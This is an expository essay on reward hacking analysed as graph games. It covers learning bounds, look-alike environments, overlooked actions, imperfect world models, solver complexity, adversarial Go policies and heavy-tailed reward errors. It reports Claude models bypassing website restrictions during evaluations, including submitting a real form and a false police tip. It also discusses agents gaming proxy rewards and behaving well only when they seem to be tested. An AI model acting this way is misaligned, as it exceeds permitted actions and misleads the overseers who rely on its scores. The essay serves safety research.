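The learner's model predicts a payoff at least as high as the real game can deliver. If the opponent keeps play in parts of the game the learner already knows, the learner gets roughly the predicted payoff, which is close to the best it could have had. If play moves into parts it doesn't know, the learner gains information, of which there is only a limited amount. With high probability, R-max comes close to the best average reward that a player can guarantee. The number of steps it needs is polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, the required accuracy and confidence, and T, the time a good policy takes to settle near its long-run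 average.

A polynomial bound can still be very large. For a game with two states, rewards between 0 and 1, a T of 10 and an error setting of 0.1, the formula requires about 512 million trials of each pair of actions in each state. This number comes from a worst-case proof, so a real learner might need far fewer.

R-max also has to recognise the current state, see the opponent's action and the payoffs, and have a complete list of actions. An agent running R-max on a proxy reward would keep trying unfamiliar actions until its return was nearly the best available, so it wouldn't miss a high-reward hack just because the hack was rare at first, as ordinary training can. A designer using R-max to protect the true reward would have to observe that reward after every move.

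### An escape too rare to observe

Suppose an agent looks after a set of records, which are either intact or lost. At each step it can use routine A or routine B. One routine is safe, and the other permanently loses the records with probability p each time. The true reward is 1 per step while the records are intact and 0 afterwards.

If p is 1 in 100,000, a designer who tests the risky routine 10,000 times has a 90% chance of seeing no loss. The two routines then look identical, but whether this matters depends on the payoff.

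| Payoff | Safe routine | Risky routine |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum with γ = 0.99 | 100 | 99.9 |
| Long-run average reward | 1 | 0 |
| Probability of never losing the records | 1 | 0 |

With discounting, the agent loses very little by choosing the wrong routine. But over an unlimited run, the risky routine is certain to lose the records eventually. An error of 0.00001 in one probability changes the value from 1 to 0.

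More tests help only if p stays the same. For any number of tests, there is a p small enough that the designer will probably see nothing. A designer who sees nothing and doesn't know which routine is risky can only guess.

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, use a similar pair of look-alike environments to prove a general result about objectives in linear temporal logic. A learner can be confident in every environment, after finitely many observations, that its policy is nearly the best one only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether a run has met the objective. "The light is on for the first two steps" meets this condition, but "the robot eventually reaches the goal", "the barrier is never up when a train passes" and most of the other objectives that graph games were designed to express do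 not.

In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Alur, Bansal and colleagues independently proved a weaker version. They also point to a learning method that does give guarantees for temporal logic, provided the learner knows the graph, meaning which transitions have a probability above zero. The learner doesn't need to know the probabilities themselves.

Discounted rewards avoid the problem because the distant future hardly counts. With γ = 0.99, everything after the first thousand steps carries about 0.004% of the total weight. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) shows that other objectives also avoid it if a program can approximate their value to any precision from a long enough opening stretch of the run.

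The impossibility result applies to R-max too. Brafman and Tennenholtz measure a policy by its average reward from the worst starting state, because a learner without prior knowledge can't be expected to avoid an irreversible mistake. In the records example, the worst starting state is one where the records are already lost. The average reward from that state is 0 whatever the agent does, so the guarantee is useless in this example. The same would be true of any arena where a single hack could do permanent damage.

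### What a lower bound on the probabilities is worth

The difficulty disappears if the designer knows a number p_min such that every possible transition has at least that probability. If an action could leave some set of states, the chance of missing the exit in n trials would be at most (1 − p_min)ⁿ. To bring this below an error tolerance δ, the designer needs

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p_min)

trials. With a p_min of 0.001 and a tolerance of 1%, about 4,600 trials are enough. With a p_min of 0.00001, it takes about 460,000.

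Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019), in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, built the first algorithm that gives statistical guarantees for reachability in stochastic games. It simulates many runs and returns an interval that very probably contains the game's value. The value is a probability, so an interval of width 1 gives no information about it. They tested the algorithm on 16 problems for 30 minutes each.

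Given only p_min, the program narrowed the interval to less than 0.1 on six of the 16 problems, but the interval still had width 1 on five. Five of the 16 were two-player games, and the interval was narrower than 0.1 on only one of those. When the program was also given the number of different states each action could lead to, the interval was narrower than 0.1 on all 16. This again suggests that knowing the edges matters more than knowing the exact probabilities.

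Ashok and colleagues regard p_min as a fairly light assumption, and for some systems it is. For example, chemists typically have bounds on reaction rates. But it is hard to see where a bound would come from for an agent that browses the web.

The guarantee also requires that either the tester chooses the opponent's moves during the simulations or the opponent plays fairly. Otherwise the opponent could hold back its best strategy until the testing was over, and the program would never learn about it. A trained model that behaves well whenever its situation looks like a test would violate this condition, even if it is not hostile.

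### Actions that the designer never thought of

Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010), in *MDPs with Unawareness*, argue that unknown states cause no major problems when the actions are known. An agent that arrives somewhere new can add the state to its model and carry on. (It does have to notice that the state is new, which would be impossible in an arena like the delivery robot's that left out the parcels.)

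Unknown actions are different, because a decision maker can't try an action it hasn't thought of. Halpern and colleagues add an "explore" action, which may reveal a new action and otherwise changes nothing; in chess, exploring would mean thinking. How well the decision maker can do depends on how the chance of discovering a new action changes as attempts fail.

Suppose exactly one action is left to find. The table shows the chance that it is still undiscovered after a given number of attempts.

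| Chance that attempt t succeeds if all earlier ones failed | After 10 | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 1/(t + 1) | 9% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1/(t + 1)² | 55% | 50.5% | 50.05% |

In the last row, the decision maker fails more than half the time however long they search. Halpern and colleagues prove that success depends on whether the chances in the first column, summed over all attempts, have a finite total. If the sum is finite and no single attempt is certain to succeed, no algorithm can guarantee nearly optimal play, even for a decision maker who knows that one action is missing and how much reward it would give. If the sum is infinite, an extension of R-max eventually succeeds, although it may take exponentially long when the sum grows very slowly.

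In this model, the person who is unaware of an action is also the one who would take it, whereas in reward hacking the agent acts and the designer may be unaware. Halpern and colleagues come close to this case when they discuss humanoid robots with more than 20 degrees of freedom, whose designers can program a few movements by hand but can't foresee all the useful ones.

A coding agent's possible actions include every command it can type. Training samples these actions repeatedly, so a hack that has a small, steady probability under the starting policy is like the first row of the table. A designer trying to list hacks in advance may be closer to the last row, because people run out of ideas. The agent can therefore find an edge missing from the designer's graph, even if it doesn't understand that the edge was missing.

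Overlooking one of the agent's moves does more harm than overlooking one of the designer's own. In a zero-sum game, an extra edge at the designer's vertices cannot lower the designer's value, and an extra edge at the agent's vertices cannot raise it. A guarantee calculated without some of the designer's moves is therefore still valid, though perhaps lower than it could be. If the calculation leaves out one of the agent's moves, the guarantee may be false.

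In the small arena with three loops, a designer who thought only of "work" would calculate a value of 1 and run the agent. A designer who also thought of "tamper" would calculate 0.2 and run it too. Both would believe they had a worst-case guarantee, but the true reward could be −10 because neither thought of "destroy".

### Players who see different games

Standard game theory can more easily represent a player who is unsure which move another player has made than one who has never thought of that move. Halpern and Rêgo (2007), in *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players*, illustrate this with two players, A and B. A can end the game immediately, which gives each player 1, or let B move. B then has two options. The first gives A 0 and B 2, and the second gives A more than 1 and B at least 2.

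If A knows about both of B's options, then A passing the move and B choosing the option A prefers is an equilibrium. But A ends the game if A has never thought of that option. The usual equilibrium concept doesn't predict this, because it assumes that A can consider what B will do.

Halpern and Rêgo replace the single game with a collection of games, one for the modeller and one for each view of the game that some player might hold. A player has a strategy for each view, and in equilibrium each strategy is a best response within its view. They prove that such an equilibrium always exists. Awareness can also change during play, since a player may learn from another player's move that the move is possible, as happened with the copying in CodeWorld.

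This framework describes the designer's predicament well but can't resolve it. Someone has to write down the modeller's game with every possible move, and a designer who could do that would already know them all.

In Halpern and Rêgo's more practical approach, a player who suspects that something is missing can add a "virtual" move for whatever they haven't thought of and estimate its payoff. Chess programs do something similar when they stop searching and score the position they have reached.

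For example, a designer might expect the agent in the small arena to work, but think there is a probability q that it will do something unforeseen worth −10 per step. Running the agent then beats shutting it down if (1 − q) − 10q is above 0, so q must be below about 9%. Under a strict worst-case analysis, q doesn't matter, and any virtual move with a negative payoff is a reason to shut the agent down. The virtual move makes the designer's doubt explicit, but the answer depends on q and the −10 payoff, and nobody has measured either.

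### Agents on real websites

In October 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. In most cases, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the model couldn't finish its task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the real-world effects minimal.

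Several cases look like edges missing from a designer's graph. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* describes a model that had to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to open or the model closed it by accident, the model went to the real site and submitted the real form. In another evaluation, the model sent a false tip to a police website. The instructions prohibited various actions, such as creating accounts, but a list of prohibited actions can include only what its writer has thought of, and this one did not include submitting forms.

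The agent can also be wrong about the arena. A model told to stop before the final step of a form submitted it several times because it expected another confirmation page. The model wasn't following a winning strategy, and a better list of prohibitions wouldn't have helped, since the instruction already covered the case.

These incidents don't show that the models were pursuing a reward. In the police case, Anthropic thought from the transcript that the model was producing example content, not trying to deceive anyone. But Anthropic is fixing or removing training environments that reward models for getting around tool restrictions, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. This suggests that reward hacking in training may have contributed to them.

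Anthropic also cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations and moved some of them offline. In game terms, it replaced an arena that nobody could map with a smaller one that its staff might be able to map. When the company tested its new detection and blocking tools on the reported cases, the tools blocked every one. The test was useful, but the designers already knew about those cases, so it gives little evidence of how the tools would handle actions that nobody has noticed yet.

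### The right reward in the wrong arena

Training can go wrong even when the reward is exactly right if the model of the arena is inaccurate. Many agents train in a simulator or in a learned world model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. If some predictions are wrong, a policy may do well in the model but badly in reality.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, from May 2026, defines this failure by analogy with hackability. Keep the reward fixed and compare two transition models, T for the real environment and T′ for the designer's version. They are exploitable if the set of available policies contains two policies π and π′ such that

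J(π) > J(π′) under T, and J(π′) > J(π) under T′.

In the records example, suppose routine A is the safe one but the simulator has the two routines swapped. Always using A is better than always using B in reality but worse in the simulator, so the two models are exploitable.

Exploitable pairs of models are almost unavoidable on large sets of policies, just as hackable pairs of rewards are. The earlier proof for rewards doesn't carry over, because the return is linear in the reward but not in the transition probabilities. The new proof is based on which small change to a policy's action probabilities raises the return fastest under each model.

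If the two models give different directions at some policy, they are exploitable for the same reason that two rewards that give different directions are hackable. Otherwise, the directions agree throughout a small region of policies. The return is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities, so its values in a small region determine its values everywhere. The two models must then rank all policies in the same order.

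A wrong model is therefore safe on such a set only if it ranks every policy correctly or gives every policy the same return. As with rewards, restricting the set to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't help.

When training is restricted to a finite list of policies, a reward function nearly always has some imperfect but unhackable proxy, but a transition model may not. The paper's counterexample has two states, each with one action that gives a reward of 1 and one that gives no reward, and a run is equally likely to start in either state. The first policy takes the rewarded action in both states, the second in only one, and the third in neither. Whatever the transition probabilities are, the first policy ranks first and the third ranks last. Every transition model therefore gives the same ranking, so no unexploitable pair of models can rank the policies differently.

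This refutes the hoped-for theorem, but no error in the model could do harm in that example. The records example is a better warning, because the simulator ranks the policies in the wrong order even though there are only two. Whether some simple condition would make finite lists safe is an open question.

### Exploitation as a special case of hacking

Any exploitable pair of transition models can be turned into a hackable pair of rewards. The models rank two policies, π and π′, differently, and π is better in the real environment under the original reward. We can define a new reward that gives each state-action pair its discounted visits under π′ minus its discounted visits under π, both counted in the real environment. Under this reward π′ beats π in that environment, so the new reward and the original are a hackable pair.

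The construction shows that a mistake about the arena can always be redescribed as a mistake about the reward, at least for those two policies. It doesn't give the designer a convenient way to find the mistake, because the new reward is built from the policies that reveal the mistake.

The converse is false, since rewards can be hackable without any error about transitions. Suppose one reward function rewards only action 1, another rewards only action 2, and the policies are "always 1" and "always 2". These rewards are hackable, but the state never affects the payoff, so no error about transitions could reverse the ranking. The simplified CodeWorld example is of this type. It has a single state, so the designer can't be wrong about its transitions, and complete knowledge of the arena would not have prevented the agent from copying the code.

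### A safe horizon

Not every reversed ranking matters, so *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* sets a tolerance ε and counts only pairs of policies that the two models rank in opposite orders, each by a margin of more than ε. It then calculates how far ahead an agent can safely plan.

Let rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let δ be the model's largest error, meaning the most by which the two models differ, for any state and action, in the probability of ending up in some set of next states. The effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 steps for γ = 0.9. No disagreement larger than ε is possible if the effective horizon is at most

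H = ½ · [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

With a tolerance of 1 and a model error of 0.01, the square root is 20 and H is 11. Planning with γ = 0.9, a horizon of 10, is then safe, but planning with γ = 0.99, a horizon of 100, is not guaranteed to be.

| Largest model error δ | Safe horizon for ε = 1 | Highest safe γ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 101 | 0.990 |
| 0.01 | 11 | 0.909 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

If the effective horizon doubles, the model's error must fall to roughly a quarter to keep the same guarantee. The formula can't be improved in general, because the records example with its routines swapped reaches the limit exactly. If the risky routine loses the records one time in 100 and γ is 0.99, the policy that scores best in the simulator earns about 50 in reality, while the other earns 100. With long-run averages, the effective horizon is infinite, so this guarantee requires a model with no error.

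Typical errors may do much less damage than the formula allows. The paper compares several pairs of models at γ = 0.9. One pair with a δ of 0.81 had a largest disagreement of 0.66, though the formula allows about 8.8. Another pair had a smaller δ of 0.64 but a largest disagreement of 4.35, where the formula allows about 8.5. A third pair ranked all the policies under comparison in the same order despite a δ of 0.14. How much a model can mislead an agent depends on both the location and the size of its errors.

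To use the formula, a designer needs a bound on the error for every state and action, including those that nobody has tested. One overlooked edge can ruin the bound. If the model has a wall where the real arena has an open door, walking forward always leads to a different state in the model than in the arena, so δ is 1 and the safe horizon for a tolerance of 1 is two steps. The theorem also requires the model and the arena to have the same actions, so it doesn't cover a door that the agent opens with a move the designer never listed.

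## When the arena is too large to solve

A designer with a complete and correct graph could calculate the value of the game, but the calculation might take too long to finish. Its running time depends on the number of vertices and on how fast the time grows with that number. In 2026 the growth rate improved a great deal for several kinds of graph game, but this does little for reward hacking, where the number of vertices is the bigger obstacle.

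### Faster algorithms

An algorithm takes polynomial time if its running time is at most a fixed power of the input size n, such as n³. A typical quasipolynomial bound is n to the power log₂ n, where the exponent grows slowly with n. For a graph with 1,024 vertices, n³ is about 10⁹, this quasipolynomial bound is about 10³⁰, and the exponential bound 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰⁸.

Parity games have had a quasipolynomial algorithm since *Deciding Parity Games in Quasi-Polynomial Time* first appeared in 2017. According to Dorfman and Zwick, until the autumn of 2026 the fastest methods for mean-payoff games either became slow when the weights were large or relied on random choices and still took more than quasipolynomial time. The techniques that had worked for parity games helped very little.

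Progress then came quickly. According to *A Decomposition Theorem and a Simple Algorithm for Contraction Fixed Points* (2026), Feodorov and Haslebacher found the first deterministic algorithm for mean-payoff games that takes less than exponential time. It also solves simple stochastic games, in which two players and chance move a token and one player wants it to reach a target. In October, OpenAI published a large set of results from an internal AI model, announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. They include quasipolynomial algorithms for mean-payoff games with and without chance moves. Soleymani and Farina independently reached quasipolynomial time for simple stochastic games in *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions*, using a more general method that also covers mean-payoff and parity games.

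The values of a discounted game solve a set of equations, one for each vertex. The obvious approach is to guess the values and repeatedly recompute each from those of its neighbours. Each pass shrinks the error, but the number of passes can be exponential if the discount factor is extremely close to 1. Soleymani and Farina instead keep a box that is certain to contain the solution, with one dimension per vertex, and shorten every side by an eighth in each round. About 104 rounds reduce the sides to a millionth of their original length.

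The hard part is deciding which end of each side to cut. The algorithm solves problems with half as many dimensions, but the answers are reliable only when the solution lies very close to an end. It then combines many of these answers by voting, a technique borrowed from machine learning.

The new bound is much better than an exponential one for large graphs, but it isn't a practical running time. When the required precision is moderate, its exponent grows with the cube of log n, where n is the number of vertices. If the hidden constants made the bound exactly 2 to the power (log₂ n)³, a graph with 1,024 vertices would need up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, compared with 2¹⁰²⁴ under an exponential bound of 2ⁿ.

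None of these games has an accepted polynomial-time algorithm. *Attractors Is All You Need* (2025) claims one for parity games, but about a year later Soleymani and Farina still reported only quasipolynomial algorithms for them. In *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (November 2026), Asadi and Chatterjee called solving simple stochastic games in polynomial time a major open problem.

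Asadi and Chatterjee themselves study harder games, in which both players choose at the same moment, as the designer and the agent do in the inspection game. A nearly optimal strategy may need probabilities so small that writing them out in full takes exponential space. They prove that a program can nevertheless check an approximation of the value in polynomial time if it comes with a suitable certificate. Finding the approximation is at least as hard as solving simple stochastic games.

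A long play doesn't by itself make a problem hard. In *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for ARRIVAL*, Fan and Kim (2026) study a token that nobody controls. It alternates between the two outgoing edges at each vertex, and the problem is to decide whether it ever reaches a given destination. On a chain of 50 vertices, the token can make more than 10¹⁵ moves before it stops. The algorithm finds the answer in polynomial time without following the walk. It doesn't solve two-player games, but it shows that a program can determine whether a very long run reaches its destination if the graph is small.

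Solvers often use strategy iteration, which can be fast even without a good worst-case bound. The program picks a strategy for one player, finds the other player's best response, improves the first strategy wherever another move looks better against that response, and repeats. In the three-vertex game from the start, suppose Max begins by going to B. Min's best response is the detour, which gives an average of 0. Staying at A then looks better for Max, so the program switches to it. No further switch improves the strategy, and the program stops with the correct value of 1.

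*Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Luo, 2026) helps explain why this works so well. It shows that if the numbers in any game are changed slightly at random, a variant of strategy iteration takes polynomial time on average. Inputs that make it slow therefore seem to depend on an exact choice of numbers.

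The two-player results also matter less for reward hacking than they might seem to, because training is a one-player problem when the designer has no move left. Dorfman and Zwick note that once one player's strategy is fixed, a program can find the other's best response in polynomial time, and the same is true of an optimal policy in an ordinary Markov decision process. So even before 2026, a program could find the best hack quickly if somebody could write the graph down.

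### Short descriptions of enormous graphs

All these running times are functions of the size of the graph. *Deciding Parity Games in Quasi-Polynomial Time*, for instance, assumes that the game's description has a length polynomial in the number of vertices. That assumption is reasonable for a level crossing, but nobody describes a language model's environment by listing its vertices.

An agent that writes 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), each from a vocabulary of 100,000, has 100,000¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁵⁰⁰⁰, possible outputs. A computer that had carried out 10¹⁸ steps a second since the Big Bang would have completed fewer than 10³⁶ steps. Even an algorithm that took one step per output could not finish in any practical amount of time, so the difference between polynomial and quasipolynomial time is irrelevant at this scale.

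Computer scientists call such an arena succinct, because a short set of rules generates a huge graph. Thirty yes-or-no variables give about a billion combinations. Go is a familiar example. Its rules take a page or two, but each of the 361 points on its board can be black, white or empty. That gives about 10¹⁷² arrangements of stones, most of them illegal.

To measure the difficulty of such games, researchers extend them to boards of any size. According to Quanta Magazine's *The Computer Scientist Who Finds Life Lessons in Games* (2023), the extended games often belong to a class of problems called PSPACE. There may not even be an efficient way to check a proposed answer to a problem in this class.

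A specification can be succinct too, as in synthesis from LTL, which Pnueli and Rosner proved in 1989 to be doubly exponential in the worst case. For illustration, if n is the length of the formula, 2 to the power 2ⁿ is about 4 billion for n = 5 and about 2 × 10¹⁹ for n = 6, and every further unit of length squares it. Even for GR(1), the graph may be exponentially large in the number of variables.

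An agent can find a good policy in a huge graph because similar situations call for similar actions. This is how training produces useful coding agents without listing every possible output. But a designer can't check every alternative, so they can't rule out a much better-scoring hack by exhaustive search. They have to work on a smaller problem to get a guarantee.

### Merging vertices

The usual method is abstraction, which merges many vertices into one. Consider a robot that earns rewards by running errands.

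| Vertex | Who moves | Possible moves, with rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Robot | Wait (1), enter the dry corridor (4), enter the wet corridor (4) |
| Dry corridor | Environment | Send the robot back to Start (0) |
| Wet corridor | Environment | Send the robot back to Start (0) or make it crash (0) |
| Crash | Environment | Stay there forever (−10 per move) |

The robot should always use the dry corridor, which gives a long-run average of (4 + 0)/2 = 2. Suppose the designer merges the two corridors to save space. The environment owns the merged vertex and gets every move it had in either corridor, so it can make the robot crash no matter which corridor the robot meant to enter. The robot's best strategy in the smaller arena is to wait, which guarantees an average of 1.

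That guarantee still holds in the full arena, where waiting also earns 1. But it is lower than the real value of 2, because the merged arena lets the environment cause a crash in a dry corridor. The robot's own vertices need the opposite treatment. When the designer merges two of them, the merged vertex may keep only moves available in both. Otherwise the robot's strategy might rely on a move that is unavailable at its actual vertex.

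If the guarantee is too low, the designer can look at how the environment wins and check whether it could do the same in the full arena. Here it wins by making the robot crash in the corridor, which is impossible if the corridor is dry. The designer therefore splits the merged vertex and recovers the value of 2. In a large arena, the designer hopes that a few splits are enough, but in the worst case ends up with the original graph.

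Abstraction can make a guarantee possible even for an agent with 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible outputs. For a coding agent, the designer could merge all situations with intact test files into one vertex and all those with altered test files into another. If the operating system blocks all writes to those files, no edge leads from the first vertex to the second. This holds regardless of what text the agent produces or how large its network is.

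The shield for the hot-water tank works on the same principle. Its 602-state game would be no harder to solve if the learner had a billion parameters instead of a hundred.

The guarantee covers only distinctions that the merged vertices preserve. If they record just the final contents of the files, copied code and original code lead to the same vertex. Also recording which files the agent has read would reveal the copying in CodeWorld, but not a solution that the model remembered from its training data. So a small safety game suits hacks that cross a clear boundary, such as altering a test or opening a forbidden folder. It helps much less with an answer that merely looks good to the grader, because a vertex for "looks good but is wrong" is useful only if a program can tell when the play has reached it.

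### Stopping early, with and without a guarantee

Another way to handle a large arena is to approximate the value. Value iteration starts every vertex at 0 and repeatedly updates it from its neighbours. Phalakarn and Hasuo (2026), in *Value Iteration for Stochastic Parity Games*, point out that stopping when the numbers hardly change, though natural, does not guarantee an accurate result.

A single vertex shows why. Suppose that at each step the token reaches the goal with probability 0.001 and otherwise stays put. It is certain to reach the goal eventually, so the value is 1. The first update raises the estimate from 0 to 0.001. A program that stops when an update changes the estimate by 0.001 or less would stop there, with an error of 0.999.

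The remedy is to calculate an upper bound as well. In this example, the upper bound stays at its starting value of 1 while the lower bound slowly rises towards it. To guarantee an error of at most 0.001, the program must run until the bounds are within 0.002 of each other, which takes about 6,200 updates. If it has to stop sooner, the gap between the bounds still shows how uncertain the result is.

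Upper bounds can get stuck, however. Suppose a player who wants to reach the goal can either stay at a vertex or leave it and reach the goal with probability 0.3. Staying forever never reaches the goal, so the value is 0.3. But each update sets the upper bound to the larger of 0.3 and the old upper bound, so it stays at 1. Phalakarn and Hasuo handle such cases in stochastic parity games by also computing where each player could win with certainty, and they prove that their two bounds converge on the value. Their method still updates every vertex, so the graph must fit in a computer's memory.

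Reinforcement learning on a large arena has no such upper bound. Like the first stopping rule, a training curve that has levelled off shows only that recent updates changed little. A hack that is still too rare to affect the curve may spread later.

### Go, where only the calculation is missing

Go is a good test of approximate solutions because it meets nearly all the assumptions of a graph game, but nobody can solve it. The two players have strictly opposed aims, both know the rules and see the whole board, and the payoff never changes. KataGo, a program that learned mostly by playing against itself, is far stronger than any human under normal conditions.

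In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang and colleagues froze a copy of KataGo and trained another program only to beat it. The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it didn't play Go well in general. Its most reliable trick was to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones, which KataGo treated as safe until it was too late to save. Human experts learned the trick and used it to win without a computer's help.

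Tseng and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They trained KataGo on positions people had constructed from the attack, trained it repeatedly against new adversaries, and switched to a different type of neural network. Some of the defended programs resisted known attacks, but none withstood an adversary trained specifically against it. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring.

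The three-vertex game shows how self-play can leave such a gap. If Max always stays at A, the token never gets to B, so Min's two replies there do equally well. Min may settle on returning the token directly, which is a best response to Max's play. It isn't optimal, because a new Max trained against this Min would go to B and average 2 instead of 1. Dorfman and Zwick note that, in general, a best response to an optimal strategy need not itself be optimal. They also prove that finding an optimal strategy for one player is as hard as solving the whole game, even when an optimal strategy for the other is already known.

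Much smaller games have the same weakness. Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, trained players by self-play for 25 million steps in Laser Tag, a grid game in which two players score by hitting each other with beams. Adversaries trained against the frozen players overtook them after fewer than 15 million steps on average, though they failed to overtake some players. In an earlier experiment with simulated robots, an adversary overtook its victim after 3% of the victim's training time. One of the adversaries in that experiment had to stop its opponent from getting past, and it succeeded by falling over and curling into a ball.

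Their other game, Simple Push, is so simple that the attack failed at first. It worked only after Czempin and Gleave added a channel that let the players send each other one of 50 symbols. The symbols had no effect on movement or scoring, so a perfect player could have ignored them, but they gave a learned player more situations in which to make mistakes.

As a defence, Czempin and Gleave trained the player against many opponents at once. In Laser Tag they used 20 to 80, and the first successful attack took longer to find when the group was larger. With n opponents, the procedure takes n + 1 times as much training as a single player. In Simple Push the adversaries no longer did better than ordinary self-play opponents, and using more than two opponents didn't help significantly more. So varied training does make attacks harder to find, but this evidence doesn't establish that none exist.

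The attacker has a structural advantage in all these cases. To be safe, the defender needs a good reply at every position any opponent could reach. Because the defender is fixed, the attacker faces a one-player game and needs only one line of play that works, which it can find without solving Go or even being good at it.

In reward hacking, the policy in training plays the attacker and the grader plays KataGo. The policy trains against a fixed reward and can score highly by exploiting one kind of grading mistake, without being good at the task. A grader that judges ordinary work better than any human could still have such a weakness, as KataGo did. This part of the game model therefore still applies, even though the policy does not aim to harm the designer.

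A reward designer is in a worse position than KataGo's developers. The rules of Go decide every game correctly, so the developers could see that KataGo had lost and study how. When an agent hacks its proxy reward, a designer who sees only that reward sees a high score.

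## When the learned reward meets unfamiliar situations

In a graph game, both players can read every payoff before play begins. With a learned reward, people have checked the payoffs in only part of the arena, and a model scores the rest. Those scores depend on the data, the network and how it happens to generalise, and nobody chooses them.

Max-min planning assumes that the unchecked part is as bad as the evidence allows. Other assumptions lead to different forecasts of what training will do.

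### Three models of the extension

In an invented example, the true reward for an answer of x paragraphs is 10x − x², which is highest at five paragraphs. People have rated only answers of one, two and three paragraphs, correctly, as 9, 16 and 21. Three models describe how a reward learned from these ratings might relate to the true reward for longer answers.

- Adversarial: the true reward of a longer answer is as low as the data permit, whatever its score. Here the data set no limit.
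- Random: the score of each longer answer is its true reward plus a chance error, unrelated to the errors on other answers.
- Structured: the learned reward follows features that went with approval in the data. Longer answers had higher ratings, so the best straight line through them, 6x + 3.3, keeps rising with length.

| Paragraphs | True reward | Score on the straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21 | 21.3 |
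| 5 | 25 | 33.3 |
| 8 | 16 | 51.3 |
| 10 | 0 | 63.3 |

The line is never off by more than 0.7 on the rated answers. A policy that follows it improves at first, because answers with four or five paragraphs really are better than answers with three, but then it gets steadily worse.

Under the adversarial model, the true reward falls as soon as the policy reaches situations outside the data. Under the random model, the score rises faster than the true reward, which may keep rising, level off or fall, depending on how the errors are distributed. The structured model predicts that the true reward will rise and then fall. It also predicts that separate training runs will produce the same hack, since the policy follows the same feature in each run.

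### Selection without an adversary

Random errors in the learned reward are enough to mislead a designer. Suppose all options are equally good and each option's score has an independent, standard normal error. The errors average zero, but the option with the highest score is the one with the largest positive error. On average, the highest score is too high by about 1.5 with 10 options, 3.2 with 1,000, and 4.9 with a million.

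The only harm to the designer in this example is an inaccurate forecast. Selection produces a real hack when the errors are larger among worse options. Suppose a policy can use a familiar behaviour with a true reward of 1, which the learned reward scores correctly. It can also choose among unfamiliar behaviours that all have a true reward of 0 and whose scores have standard normal errors.

| Unfamiliar behaviours available | Average score of the winner | Average true reward of the winner |
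|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 1.59 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 2.51 | Almost 0 |

Each row has a higher score and a lower true reward than the one above it. Training led the policy to behaviours with large errors because those behaviours had the highest scores. This happened even though the learned reward has no bias towards the unfamiliar behaviours and no adversary placed the errors.

This doesn't happen if the errors are independent normal noise with the same variance everywhere. That is the regressional mechanism described earlier, in which selecting harder still helps. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the rule for a normally distributed true reward, whose expected value rises by a fixed fraction of any rise in score. That fraction is the true reward's variance divided by the total variance.

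A learned reward could also avoid overrating the winner by moving its uncertain scores towards the average. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses an ideal version of this in a proof. Its proxy is the expected true reward given all the data, so the expected true reward of whatever the policy selects equals its expected score. In the table above, such a proxy would score every unfamiliar behaviour at 0, and the policy would stay with the familiar one. Ordinary reward-model training does not guarantee scores like these.

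### Light and heavy tails

El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved that the damage errors can do depends on the tail of their distribution. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Normally distributed errors are light-tailed.

The usual penalty is based on KL divergence, which is the logarithm of how much more likely each output has become, averaged over the new policy's outputs. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that with heavy-tailed errors, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score while its KL divergence is arbitrarily close to zero.

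Suppose an output's error exceeds t with probability 1/t², for any t above 1. A policy raises that probability to 10/t and otherwise behaves as before.

| Threshold t | New share of outputs above t | KL divergence | Gain in average score | Largest gain if errors were standard normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 | 20 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 20 | 0.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 20 | 0.02 |

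In the last row the policy behaves as before in 99.999% of cases, so its true reward has hardly changed. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. The score can grow without limit while the true reward is no better than the reference policy's. Tightening the penalty doesn't help, because the policy can switch to rarer and more extreme hacks.

The χ² penalty from the correlated-proxies work does better here. The χ² divergence is about 100 in all three rows, so the penalty doesn't vanish as the hacks get rarer. But it would also fail if the tail were even heavier.

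With light-tailed errors that are independent of the true reward, the KL penalty works, though it is hardly needed. If the true reward and the error both have a standard deviation of 1 among the reference policy's outputs, a KL divergence of 1 raises the score by 2 and the true reward by 1, and a divergence of 4 raises them by 4 and 2. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that if the true reward has no upper limit, it grows without limit as the designer weakens the penalty.

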